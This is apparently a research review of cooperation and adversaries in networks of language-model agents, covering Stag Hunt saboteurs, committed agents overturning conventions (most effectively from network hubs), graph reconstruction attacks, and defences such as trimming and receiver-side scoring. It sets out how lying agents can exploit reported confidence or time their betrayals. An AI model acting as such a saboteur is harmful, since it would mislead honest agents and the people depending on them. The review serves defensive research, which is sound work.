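With 20 trials of each version, the ring would take 320 trials, or 12,800 model calls. The design is fairly efficient because every trial helps to measure every feature. For example, comparing the 160 trials that include the safety question with the 160 that don't would measure the question's effect. Broadcast would take another 6,400 calls. It needs only eight versions because there is nothing to filter from the record.

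The possible causes predict different results:

- If knowing about hidden messages is what matters, adding the visibility statement to the silent ring should make cooperation collapse, even without the safety question.
- If the safety question does the damage, removing it from the disclosed ring should restore most of the cooperation.
- If agents cooperate because the group looks small, telling those in the silent ring that there are four players should be enough to reduce cooperation.

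More than one could be true. The safety question might matter only when the agent also knows that some messages are hidden. The factorial design would reveal this combined effect, whereas changing one feature at a time might miss it.

Part of the answer may already be in the raw model responses that El Mir and colleagues have published, which include the first-round choices in every condition. Agents have no record of earlier rounds when they make those choices, so a collapse in the first round would have to come from the prompt. A collapse that built up over later rounds would suggest agents were also reacting to earlier failures.

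An announcement would test the proposed explanation more directly. The experimenter could limit each message to "stag" or "hare" and, whenever it was true, add this sentence to every agent's prompt: "All four players sent 'stag', and all four are reading this sentence." The individual messages would stay hidden, but the agents would no longer have to guess what unseen players had said. If that guessing causes the collapse, cooperation should recover.

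### A liar in the star

El Mir and colleagues also placed a constant saboteur in the disclosed star, either as the hub or as an outer agent. Honest agents hunted stag 13.3% of the time when the hub lied and 27.7% when it was honest. The researchers conclude that the two weaknesses, lying agents and restricted communication, "interact multiplicatively".

If the effects of the saboteur and the star network multiply, a saboteur should reduce cooperation by the same proportion in a star as in broadcast. In broadcast, honest agents hunted stag 50% of the time with a saboteur, about 61% of the 82% rate in the disclosed version without one. The disclosed star had a rate of 24% without a saboteur, so the predicted rate with one is about 15%. This is close to the result with a lying hub but far below the result with an honest hub, which was no lower than in a star without any saboteur.

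A simpler possibility is that all three results reflect the different mix of honest agents in each condition. A star without a saboteur has one honest hub and three honest outer agents. When the hub is the saboteur, only the outer agents remain, and when an outer agent is the saboteur, the hub is one of three honest agents. The results would fit if hubs, which can see every word, hunted stag 55% of the time and outer agents 13%, with or without a saboteur.

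| Disclosed star | Honest agents | Predicted stag choices | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No saboteur | 1 hub, 3 outer | 24% | 24% |
| Lying hub | 3 outer | 13% | 13.3% |
| Lying outer agent | 1 hub, 2 outer | 27% | 27.7% |

Two rates were chosen to fit three numbers, so the fit provides only one test of the assumption. The actual rates for hubs and outer agents, which the published responses should contain, could prove it wrong. But a saboteur plausibly made little difference, because every hunt in the disclosed star failed even without one, and the honest agents had already learned not to expect success.

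The researchers' explanation is that an honest hub sustains more trust at the start. That is hard to reconcile with the first round, when a lying hub sends "stag", as an honest one probably would. Outer agents can't distinguish the two until they see the hub's first action.

The star network also did not make the saboteur more harmful. Honest agents earned 2.6 points a round with a lying hub and 2.2 with an honest hub, compared with 1.5 alongside a saboteur in the broadcast network. The most suspicious groups earned the most, which is inevitable when only hunting hare earns points. A stag hunt that needed only three of the four agents would be a fairer test.

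### How people respond to missing knowledge

Korkmaz and colleagues tested Chwe's theory on 165 people recruited online. Each person played in a series of five-player groups, without knowing that the other four players were programs that followed the theory's predictions. Staying out paid 50 units. Joining paid 150 if enough others joined and nothing if they didn't, so joining was worthwhile if the chance of enough others joining was above one third. This threshold is close to the 30% in the four-player Stag Hunt.

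One comparison isolates the effect of knowing what the others know. In a fully connected group, people who needed at least three others to join could see how many partners each of the others required. Some also saw a map showing that all five players were connected, while the rest saw only their own links. The theory predicts that everyone with the map will join and no one without it will. Without messages, 61% to 79% joined with the map and 59% to 79% without it, depending on how many partners the others required. The difference was not statistically significant.

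Messages had a much larger effect. Among people who needed only one partner, but whose neighbours all needed three, 86% joined when they had neither messages nor a map. With messages, only 18% did, because the programs truthfully announced that they would stay out. So people seem to have started optimistic and changed their minds when they received bad news, whereas the LLM agents in the disclosed ring became pessimistic without any bad news, at least in the first round.

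The comparison is loose. The people without a map could still see what all their partners required, whereas the LLM agents in the ring couldn't see the word from one of their partners. The people's instructions also didn't include a question about whether it was safe to cooperate. Earlier experiments cited by Korkmaz and colleagues gave mixed results on how much common knowledge matters to people. In one, people were most likely to cooperate in a two-player stag hunt when they had common knowledge. In another, under particular conditions, they coordinated more often with a limited version, in which each knew only that the others knew.

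McCubbins and Weller (2019), in *Coordination, Communication, and Information*, found that people coordinated more easily when they had more connections and when they knew more about the network. Well-connected players helped the group, but only if the others knew enough to identify them. The LLM agents were given a different kind of information, which may explain why the two results seem opposed. Learning how the players are connected can help a player predict what the others will do, whereas an LLM agent in the disclosed ring learned only that it was missing something. Giving LLM agents the full map of the network would show whether they can use it as people did.

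### Other networks of language-model agents

Few experiments combine a small network, LLM agents and a coordination game, and results from other tasks can't substitute for them. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) review work on how attacks spread between agents in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. They argue that network structure, message routing and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain, and they cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues of groups with malicious members. Their argument concerns the spread of bad content, but an agent in the disclosed ring can fail to cooperate without receiving any.

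De Curtò and de Zarzà compared networks in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, mainly using a prisoner's dilemma with 40 agents. Cooperation was highest in networks that combined tight local clusters with a few long-distance links. But a fixed formula updated each agent's tendency to cooperate, with the language model's advice as one input, so the network's effect may come more from the formula than from the model.

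### Whether to tell agents about the network

El Mir and colleagues warn that software that shows agents their roles or the communication graph may undermine coordination. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate security reason to keep the graph secret: an attacker who knows it can pick out the agents with the most connections or privileges. The design may also be valuable intellectual property.

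A capable attacker could work out the graph even if it were left out of the agents' prompts. Cheung and colleagues tested agents arranged in chains, trees and stars that worked together on exam questions and mathematics problems. They assumed the attacker had the messages between agents but didn't know who had sent them to whom. The best attack reconstructed most of the links, scoring over 0.87 on a scale where 1 means finding every link with no false ones.

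Their defence lowered the score to 0.62 by adding fake links that carry plausible but unnecessary messages. The system's answers hardly changed in any of the 18 combinations of model, network and task. However, the defence chooses fake messages that have little effect on the receiver, and these tasks involve no trust between agents. In a stag hunt, an extra "stag" or "hare" message is evidence about what a player will do, so a fake one might change the outcome.

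Hiding the graph from honest agents is also risky. In the silent trials, every agent was an honest model and nearly all favored hunting stag, so they could safely take the words they saw at face value. El Mir and colleagues did not test a silent restriction with a saboteur present, where the agents could do much worse.

Suppose A, B, C and D are in a silent ring and C is the saboteur. In the first round, A gets 0 points, although it can see that B and D hunted stag. B and D can see that C betrayed them, so they may switch to hare in the second round. A can't see C, so it will look to A as if B and D broke their word for no reason. A hidden restriction could therefore lead agents to distrust the wrong partners, and any defence based on a player's record would lead to the same mistake.

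Designers have options between showing agents the whole graph and telling them nothing. They could tell each agent that it receives only some of the messages, without suggesting that this makes cooperation dangerous, and have the program announce to everyone how many players sent "stag". The announcement would give all the agents the same information without showing who is connected to whom. It would not protect them from a saboteur, because the program would count the saboteur's false "stag" along with the rest.

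## How many committed agents overturn a convention, and where they sit

In El Mir and colleagues' four-agent star, every hunt failed whether or not the hub lied, so the experiment couldn't show how much damage a badly placed adversary can do. Larger networks are better suited to that question, and studies of them mostly use the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to say the same word. The adversaries are committed agents, which always say one word but don't try to deceive. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention.

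### The classical game

In the classical version of the naming game, each agent keeps a list of words. At every step, one randomly chosen agent speaks and another listens. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to its list. All the agents eventually end up with the same single word, even though no rule requires the group to agree.

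Suppose every agent holds "B", and a few committed agents start saying "A". An agent that hears "A" then holds both words, until it hears one of them again and deletes the other. When committed agents are rare, the next word is nearly always "B", so the group recovers. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, calculated that this recovery fails once committed agents make up 9.79% of a very large population in which any two agents can meet. About 65% of agents still hold only "B" just below that share, but "B" disappears just above it. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) also gives a threshold of around 10%.

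The threshold is less absolute in a finite group, because a run of chance meetings will eventually overturn the old word however few agents are committed. Below the threshold, the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group, so doubling the group roughly squares the wait, whereas above it, doubling the group adds only a fixed amount to the wait. A measured critical mass therefore depends partly on how long the experimenter waits.

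The threshold also depends on the rules. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that it falls to 7.2% if only the listener changes its list after a meeting. For people, the usual figure is 25%, from a controlled experiment that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018. Estimates from outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some linguistic and political changes to 40% for women in leadership positions.

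### Language models in the naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced the fixed rules with language models. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists both letters and the points from its own last few meetings. Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on a shared letter, although their prompts never mentioned a group.

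Agents in this game can't tell their partners apart. The prompt describes a 100-round partnership with a single "Player 2", although each agent keeps meeting different partners. When a committed agent says the wrong letter, it looks as if the usual partner has switched, which is a better reason to switch than one stranger's refusal to follow the convention would be. Agents that knew who had said what could learn to ignore the committed agents, so these thresholds may be lower than in a group that keeps such records.

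Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the critical mass by filling every agent's memory with successful meetings on one letter and then adding committed agents that promoted the other. The letters were M and Q. M was the stronger, meaning that groups starting with empty memories chose it more often.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
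| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Flint Ashery and colleagues report that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%. The lower figure is a single agent, and the upper figure is a majority. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the letter Q even without committed agents. Comparisons between the models are rough, because one agent in a group of 24 is about four percentage points. The Llama 3 groups were also larger, their agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and they had three runs per letter instead of ten.

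### Why a preference for a word moves the threshold

An initial preference for one letter doesn't seem to explain why groups settled on M or Q. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference between the two on its first choice. Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, yet all 40 of its groups settled on M. Agents did show an initial preference when they could choose from the whole alphabet. They overwhelmingly picked A, and A became the convention.

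Llama 3.1 showed a preference only once it had a history in memory. After saying M and hearing Q, then saying Q and hearing M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout, an unbiased agent would choose Q 85% of the time, but Llama 3.1 did so only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would miss this bias.

A simplified agent shows how much such a bias can matter. Suppose each agent remembers the last five words it heard and switches to a new word if at least k of them were the new word. Let p be the committed share of a large, fully mixed population and q the share of all spoken words that are the new word. Then

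q = p + (1 − p) × f(q),

where f(q) is the chance that at least k of five words are the new one. If p is small, q settles just above p. Past a certain p, each agent that switches persuades more agents to switch than the group can win back, and q rises until every agent uses the new word.

| New words needed among the last five | Critical mass |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 16.5% |
| 4 | 40% |

If agents say M whenever at least two of their last five words were M, they say Q only when at least four were Q. A committed group of 3% can then move the population from Q to M, while moving it back takes 40%. A fairly mild bias in how agents use their memories is therefore enough to produce differences like those Flint Ashery and colleagues found.

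The rule in the middle row is the sensible one for this game, because with these payoffs an agent should say whatever more than half of its partners will say. If 16% of partners say the new word, an agent that keeps the old one averages 76 points and one that switches averages −26. A committed sixth of the population can still overturn the convention, because each agent remembers only five words and some agents will happen to hear mostly the new one. Under the same majority rule, the critical mass is 11% with a memory of three words and approaches 50% as the memory gets very long.

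### Rival words and detours

The critical mass, or share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, depends on the word that challenges it. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) compared eight emotion words in simulated populations of four small open models. For one pair of words with a DeepSeek model, overturning one word took committed agents making up 3% of the population, while reversing the change took over 63%. Some changes were impossible with any number of committed agents.

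The critical mass also depends on the size of the population. In small groups it can vary substantially from run to run, and as the group grows it may rise or fall before it levels off. A threshold measured on 24 agents is therefore a poor estimate of the threshold for thousands.

If moving a group directly from one word to another is too hard, committed agents can also establish a third word first and then move the group on from there. The same agents can carry out both steps, so there need only be enough of them for the harder one. Even when the numbers for both steps were added together, some detours through a single word needed fewer committed agents than the direct change, but these made up less than 10% of such detours. A few words were the intermediate step in many of these shorter routes, and some detours established words that no direct attempt could.

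Briefly promoting a third word before switching to the target can reduce the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, even if the group never settles on that third word. In one simulated Qwen population with three words available, this approach took 14% of the population, compared with 17% for a direct change. If the committed agents waited too long to switch, the third word took over instead. An experimenter who tests one rival word at a time can therefore overestimate how secure a convention is.

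### From live models to lookup tables

All of these LLM populations were fully mixed, so any two agents could meet. Passaro and colleagues put the agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 nodes. Calling a live model for every choice would have been too expensive, so they replaced the model with a lookup table. With two words and a memory of up to five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 possible memories, and the table gives the probability that the agent chooses each word for each memory. An earlier study had extracted these tables from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and had checked that they closely reproduced the behaviour of live agents.

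The tables are a good substitute for models in this game, but they can't respond to anything outside it. The agents exchange single words, so a committed agent can't argue its case and an honest one can't ask why its partner keeps repeating the same word. The agents also know nothing about their network, and such knowledge seemed to matter a great deal for El Mir and colleagues' agents.

The word pairs, such as "she" and "he", came from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Passaro and colleagues compared a fully mixed population with three networks. In the first, a regular network, every agent has four links. In the second, links are spread nearly evenly, with an average of 4.8 per agent. In the third, links are spread very unevenly, with an average of 8.6. Most agents in that network have fewer than ten links, but a few hubs have up to 100.

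Agreement generally took longer on sparser networks for three of the four models. The largest slowdown was twelvefold, for one word pair with QwQ on the regular network. Another QwQ pair took only 1.3 times as long as in the fully mixed population, and with 16 links per agent no QwQ pair took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama showed no consistent pattern. In one case sparseness helped Llama agents, which never agreed on "young" or "old" when fully mixed but always did on the regular and nearly even networks. The benefit disappeared when the simulation kept reshuffling each agent's neighbours, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

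### What a hub is worth

Passaro and colleagues measured the critical mass in populations of 10,000. They filled every ordinary agent's memory with agreement on the old word, committed a fixed number of agents to the other word, and ran the simulation 200 times. If the population switched in at least half the runs, they tried fewer committed agents; otherwise, they tried more. They halved the range of possible thresholds each time until it was no wider than 100 agents. At the resulting threshold, an attack succeeds about half the time.

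The table shows the median number of committed agents needed, across all four models, eleven word pairs and both directions of change.

| Where the committed agents sit | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with the most links | 260 (2.6%) | 640 (6.4%) |
| Random positions | 1,600 (16.0%) | 1,280 (12.8%) |
| Agents with the fewest links | 3,490 (34.9%) | 1,540 (15.4%) |

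Despite these different numbers, the committed agents have almost the same share of the conversation. The simulation's main rule picks a link at random and lets the two agents at its ends talk, so an agent with twice as many links talks twice as often. On the very uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents average 55 links each, so 260 committed agents at the hubs do about 16% of the talking, the same share as 1,600 at random positions. When the committed agents are the 3,490 with the fewest links, four or five each, they do between 16% and 17%. On the nearly even network, the share is about 13% for all three placements.

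An earlier result fits the same explanation. Mistry and colleagues found that the theoretical threshold in their version of the game falls from 7.2% of the population to 0.1% if the committed agents are the most talkative ones, although it was nearer 0.2% in simulations. The most talkative 0.1% of agents in their model do about 7.2% of the talking.

A hub is therefore dangerous because it takes part in so many exchanges, and an agent that has many contacts but rarely talks to them should be much less useful to an attacker. To study how quickly groups agree, Passaro and colleagues also used a second rule, under which every agent starts the same number of exchanges. A typical hub then talks about five times as often as an agent with four or five links, compared with nearly 13 times under the main rule. Attacking hubs would therefore probably give a smaller advantage under the second rule, but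 they don't report critical masses for it.

Conventions also vary widely around the medians. The mean for hubs on the very uneven network is 9.0%, more than three times the median. With committed agents at the hubs of this network, three of QwQ's conventions survived until almost 98% of the population was committed. Two of Llama's conventions collapsed on the same network without any committed agents. An attacker would also have to find the hubs, but Cheung and colleagues reconstructed small agent networks from their messages, which suggests that this may be possible.

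### When fully mixed tests are misleading

A fully mixed population has no hubs, so a test on one can't show how few committed agents could overturn a convention by occupying hubs. It can also give a misleading estimate of how many are needed at random positions. The table gives the median number needed in a population of 10,000.

| Model | Word to overturn | Regular network, four links each | Very uneven network | Fully mixed |
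| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | stronger | 1,220 | 1,540 | 1,660 |
| GPT-4o | weaker | 510 | 900 | 1,020 |
| Phi-4 | stronger | 1,280 | 2,110 | 2,880 |
| Phi-4 | weaker | 1,020 | 1,860 | 2,620 |
| QwQ-32B | stronger | 4,220 | 3,710 | 4,350 |
| QwQ-32B | weaker | 700 | 1,410 | 2,300 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | stronger | 3,070 | 2,560 | 2,370 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | weaker | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Conventions were easier to overturn on networks than in fully mixed populations for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for QwQ's weaker words. With Phi-4's weaker words, an attack needs about 2,600 agents in a fully mixed population but about 1,000 on the regular network, so testing only the mixed population would overestimate the number needed on the network.

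Uneven exposure is a likely reason. If 12% of a fully mixed population is committed, every ordinary agent hears the new word from committed agents in about 12% of its meetings. In a network where each agent has four fixed neighbours, 60% of agents have no committed neighbour, 33% have one and 7% have two or more. Agents in the last group hear the new word in at least half of their meetings, so they are likely to switch and then expose their other neighbours to it. Xie and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in the classical game, where populations tipped slightly earlier on sparse random networks than when fully mixed.

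Words were expected to be easiest to overturn on the regular network and hardest in the fully mixed population, and this ordering held in five of the eight rows. Llama's stronger words were instead hardest to overturn on the regular network. Fixed neighbours can also keep reminding each other of the old word, and this may outweigh the extra exposure for a model that returns readily to its preferred word, but Passaro and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The networks made no consistent difference for QwQ's stronger words, and the numbers for Llama's weaker words are too small to compare.

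## Adding defences and checking what they protect

A committed agent can overturn a convention because the other agents give its words as much weight as anyone else's. Defences are meant to reduce that weight or make the adversary's behaviour matter less. They can change the numbers agents read, the network, the game, how agents judge each sender, or how the group votes.

### Trimming the numbers agents read

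Anand and Pappas tested trimming on groups of 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. In each round they read the previous round's proposals and made new ones. A game succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number after a fixed number of rounds. Adversaries therefore couldn't block agreement by refusing to vote, as they could in Berdoz and colleagues' game. Instead, prompts told some adversaries to pull the group towards 50 and others towards 0, so that the honest agents would split.

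To defend the group, a program trimmed the set of proposals and showed each honest agent only those that remained. The agent then chose its next number freely. The classical proof doesn't cover these agents because it assumes that agents apply a fixed averaging rule. The table shows how often groups agreed in sets of ten trials. A higher temperature makes a model's output more random.

| Temperature | No adversaries | Two adversaries | Two, with filter | Four adversaries | Four, with filter |
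| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With 15 honest agents, the classical limit of 3f + 1 allows seven adversaries, so the unfiltered groups often failed where agreement was possible. Giving them 30 rounds instead of ten didn't reliably help. In the main test, with 30 trials per condition, the filter kept agreement near 100% even with more than seven adversaries. Anand and Pappas point out that the limit holds even against the strongest possible adversary, and theirs was weaker. Their adversaries didn't send different messages to different agents, so every honest agent saw almost the same trimmed list.

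The exact rates are uncertain. Without the filter, the share of trials in which groups with two adversaries agreed ranged from 10% to 70% across five sets of ten trials, which seem to have differed only in the number of rounds. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. But the filter's advantage is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

Overestimating the number of adversaries did no harm. With f set to 6, all ten groups reached agreement in each condition, with zero, two or four adversaries. Without the filter, six, three and two groups did, respectively. The filter therefore helped even in groups with no adversaries. Removing 12 of about 15 proposals leaves an agent with only the two or three middle numbers, which almost determines its choice. Part of the benefit probably comes from helping honest models settle on a number.

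On a less connected network, which met the theoretical condition for up to four adversaries, groups mostly agreed without the filter, and the filter added little. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the network's dense links, but density can't explain why groups needed the filter on a complete graph, which is denser.

Trimming takes no extra model calls, but it requires values that a program can sort and an upper limit on the number of adversaries. The group may also settle on a number that no agent started with, which Berdoz and colleagues would count as invalid. The adversaries here pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and their prompts didn't mention the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler adversary could evade it.

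### Judging the senders

A program can't average two explanations or two multiple-choice answers, so other defences give more weight to answers that seem more reliable. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each agent gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1, and adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In a second version, a small classifier estimates each agent's confidence from the model's internal activity.

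Zheng and colleagues report that their method works when six of seven agents are Byzantine, far beyond the classical limit. But these Byzantine agents are weaker models that follow the protocol and don't lie about their confidence. For each task, the researchers also picked ten questions that the stronger model answered well and the weaker one answered badly.

With the classifier, the number of agents with the right answer rose from one of seven to all seven in a complete graph, three in a chain, and two in a star with the strong agent on the outside. These counts match the strong agent plus its direct neighbours, so the method spread the right answer a single step through the network. Stated confidence worked less well. On questions about whether a request was safe to answer, it raised accuracy from 25.7% to 30.0% in a complete graph but lowered it from 17.1% to 4.3% in a star with a weak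 hub.

A liar can defeat the first version by claiming a confidence of 1. Lee and colleagues therefore have the receiver do the scoring, in a method they call Self-Anchored Consensus:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and scores the answers it receives, ignoring any confidence they report.
3. Among the neighbours that it scored below itself, it discards the F with the lowest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
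4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, writes a new answer of its own and scores that.

The agents repeat the last three steps for T rounds. Each agent makes one model call for its first answer and two in each round, one for scoring and one for rewriting, so n agents make n(1 + 2T) calls. With seven agents and six rounds, that is 91 calls per question, 13 times as many as if each agent answered only once.

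Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups of seven. Most groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, which sent a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence. The table shows the average accuracy in a complete graph before and after the agents talked.

| Questions | Strong model | Sender reports confidence | Receiver computes score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
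| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25, three adversaries and no weak agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

These averages include the adversaries. On the commonsense questions, the six honest agents' accuracy fell from about 80% to 17% when they relied on reported confidence, but stayed at about 81% when they did their own scoring. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, even with only thirty questions.

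The agents could have matched the 69.5% by ignoring each other. Talking helped on MATH-500, where the weak agents improved from 42% to 55% and the strong ones from 68% to 72%. It slightly hurt accuracy on HMMT-25, a set of competition problems, where the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got everything right alone but 93% right after six rounds of discussion. Self-Anchored Consensus mostly prevented the damage a liar can do, but used 13 times as much compute as not talking. A useful comparison would give each agent 13 independent attempts and take its most common answer.

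Claiming full confidence also exploits a weakness in Zheng and colleagues' method but has no effect on Self-Anchored Consensus, where receivers ignore such claims and score answers themselves. To defeat Self-Anchored Consensus, an adversary would need to send wrong answers that look right to the receiving model. Ju and colleagues' trained adversary often persuaded honest agents of wrong answers, so receivers that do their own scoring may be vulnerable too. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident weak agent could give correct answers low scores and discard them.

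### What the guarantee covers

Lee and colleagues prove two properties of their method for (F + 1)-robust networks in which at most F of each reliable agent's neighbours are Byzantine. They also count weak agents as Byzantine, so they set F to 3.

The first property is that every answer an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer. This doesn't prevent the agent from discarding a correct answer and keeping a wrong one. Suppose F is 1, and an agent gives its own correct answer 0.9, an adversary's persuasive wrong answer 0.8, and a reliable neighbour's correct but badly explained answer 0.4. It discards the neighbour's answer and keeps the adversary's. The guarantee still holds, because 0.8 is higher than 0.4. All the scores come from the agent's own judgement, so the guarantee can't be better than that judgement.

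The argument also fails for unreliable agents. A weak agent might score its own wrong answer 0.2, an adversary's answer 0.3 and every reliable answer 0.9. It discards only answers that score below its own, so it keeps the adversary's answer even though it scored every reliable answer higher.

The second property is that after each agent discards up to F senders, at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. But that agent could be the adversary. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reliable agents stay connected to each other, which doesn't follow, because an agent may discard honest senders. (2F + 1)-robustness would be enough to guarantee this connection, but with F = 3 a complete graph needs at least 13 agents to reach it.

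### Voting without a leader

In some systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents accept or reject it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes two such designs. In BlockAgents, the leader's proposal goes through several rounds of debate and needs a majority. In Trusted MultiLLMN, leadership rotates, agents with better reputations have more votes, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the voting weight. In both designs, several bad leaders in a row can delay a decision for a long time, and voters may accept a mediocre proposal when another agent had a better one.

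Jo's system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents answer the question independently. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it is logically consistent and whether it invents facts, and send their scores to each other. They then combine the five-part scores for each answer by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The answer with the highest combined score wins. Signatures and a reliable broadcast protocol prevent agents from sending conflicting messages to different agents.

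On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote. But Jo only simulated the votes, assuming that the leader always proposed the worst answer that could still pass. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under the majority rule. An average leader would do better. The speed comparison also assumes the worst case, in which bad leaders take their turns one after another. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many Byzantine agents there were, while the simulated leaders took longer with each additional Byzantine agent.

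Jo tested the geometric median on one question with eight honest evaluators and up to seven dishonest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave 100 points to a Byzantine worker's answer and 0 to all the others. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but chose the Byzantine worker's answer with seven. Jo also published the honest evaluators' total scores, so readers can work out what simpler rules would have chosen.

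| Dishonest evaluators | Plain average of total scores | Geometric median | Ordinary median of total scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to 5 | correct | correct | correct |
| 6 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | correct |

In this example, the geometric median tolerates only one more dishonest evaluator than a plain average, and the ordinary median tolerates more than either. The honest evaluators provided most of the protection by giving the Byzantine answer an average of 23 points out of 100, against 89 for the best answer. They could spot it easily because Jo had created the Byzantine answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. They were less reliable at judging honest mistakes, and ranked one wrong answer above two correct ones.

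DecentLLMs is also expensive to run. The evaluators ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are much stronger than the small models that wrote the answers, so one evaluator answering the question alone might do better than the whole system. An adversary could defeat the system by controlling most of the evaluators, or by finding a wrong answer that honest evaluators tend to score highly. Such an answer is easier to find if the evaluators run on similar models and make the same mistakes.

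### Adding links

A better-connected network gives honest agents more messages to compare, but also more text to read in every round. Lee and colleagues tried a design that reaches the required robustness with fewer links than a complete graph. On the commonsense questions, its final accuracy was 66.7%, against 69.5% for the complete graph and 66.2% for a random network. These differences mean little with only 30 questions, so the sparser design may be able to replace the complete graph and give agents less to read.

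All the tested networks met the (F + 1)-robustness condition, so the results can't show whether the condition matters. Testing that would require running the same agents and adversary on a network that fails the condition, such as a ring.

### When there is no right answer

All these defences help agents settle on a number or a correct answer, but in the Stag Hunt the agents have to judge each other's intentions. A receiver that scores messages by their content will give a saboteur's "stag" the same score as an honest agent's. When all four players send "stag", trimming has nothing to remove, and a vote would only confirm the plan they have all announced.

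In El Mir and colleagues' game, a sender's record is easier to score than an answer, because no model has to judge what is correct.

Suppose an agent uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate a sender's reliability as (k + 1)/(m + 2), where the sender has kept k of its m promises. The estimate starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one broken promise and 1/4 after two. If the agent is sure of its other two partners, it needs 30% confidence in this one to hunt stag, so it should keep hunting stag after the first broken promise and switch to hare after the second. If it gives each of the other two a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all three join is 27% after one broken promise, so it should switch then.

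El Mir and colleagues' Qwen agent trusted the saboteur again even though its prompt contained the full history. A program could count the promises each sender has kept and print "kept 0 of 4 promises" beside the sender's next message, which would take very little compute. An adversary could still keep its promises in unimportant rounds and break them when more is at stake.

### Records, mediators and contracts

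*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such remedies on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. Each model was told to maximise its own points. The games included a two-player Stag Hunt and four social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which individual and group interests conflict.

With records, agents met new partners every round and saw how those partners had behaved recently. With a mediator, they could hand over their move to a program whose plan everyone knew in advance. With a contract, they could agree to binding payments that depended on what each player did. The agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves. The table gives the average payoff in the Stag Hunt, where the best joint result is 5 points each. For the dilemmas, it gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that agents achieved.

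| Remedy | Stag Hunt | Four social dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, one round | 3.67 | 7% |
| Same partner every round | 4.79 | 59% |
| New partners, with their records | 4.96 | 32% |
| New partners, with their records and their past partners' records | 4.89 | 23% |
| Mediator | 4.71 | 70% |
| Contract | 4.33 | 80% |

Of the four kinds of remedy, records did best in the Stag Hunt and worst in the dilemmas, while contracts did the reverse. A likely reason is that a Stag Hunt player only needs to be confident that its partner will join. In a dilemma, a player gains by defecting even against a partner it trusts, so it needs a penalty or reward to cooperate. Contracts may also be too complicated for weaker models. In the Stag Hunt, GPT-4o earned 3.53 points with contracts and 3.25 without, while Qwen3-30B earned about the same either way.

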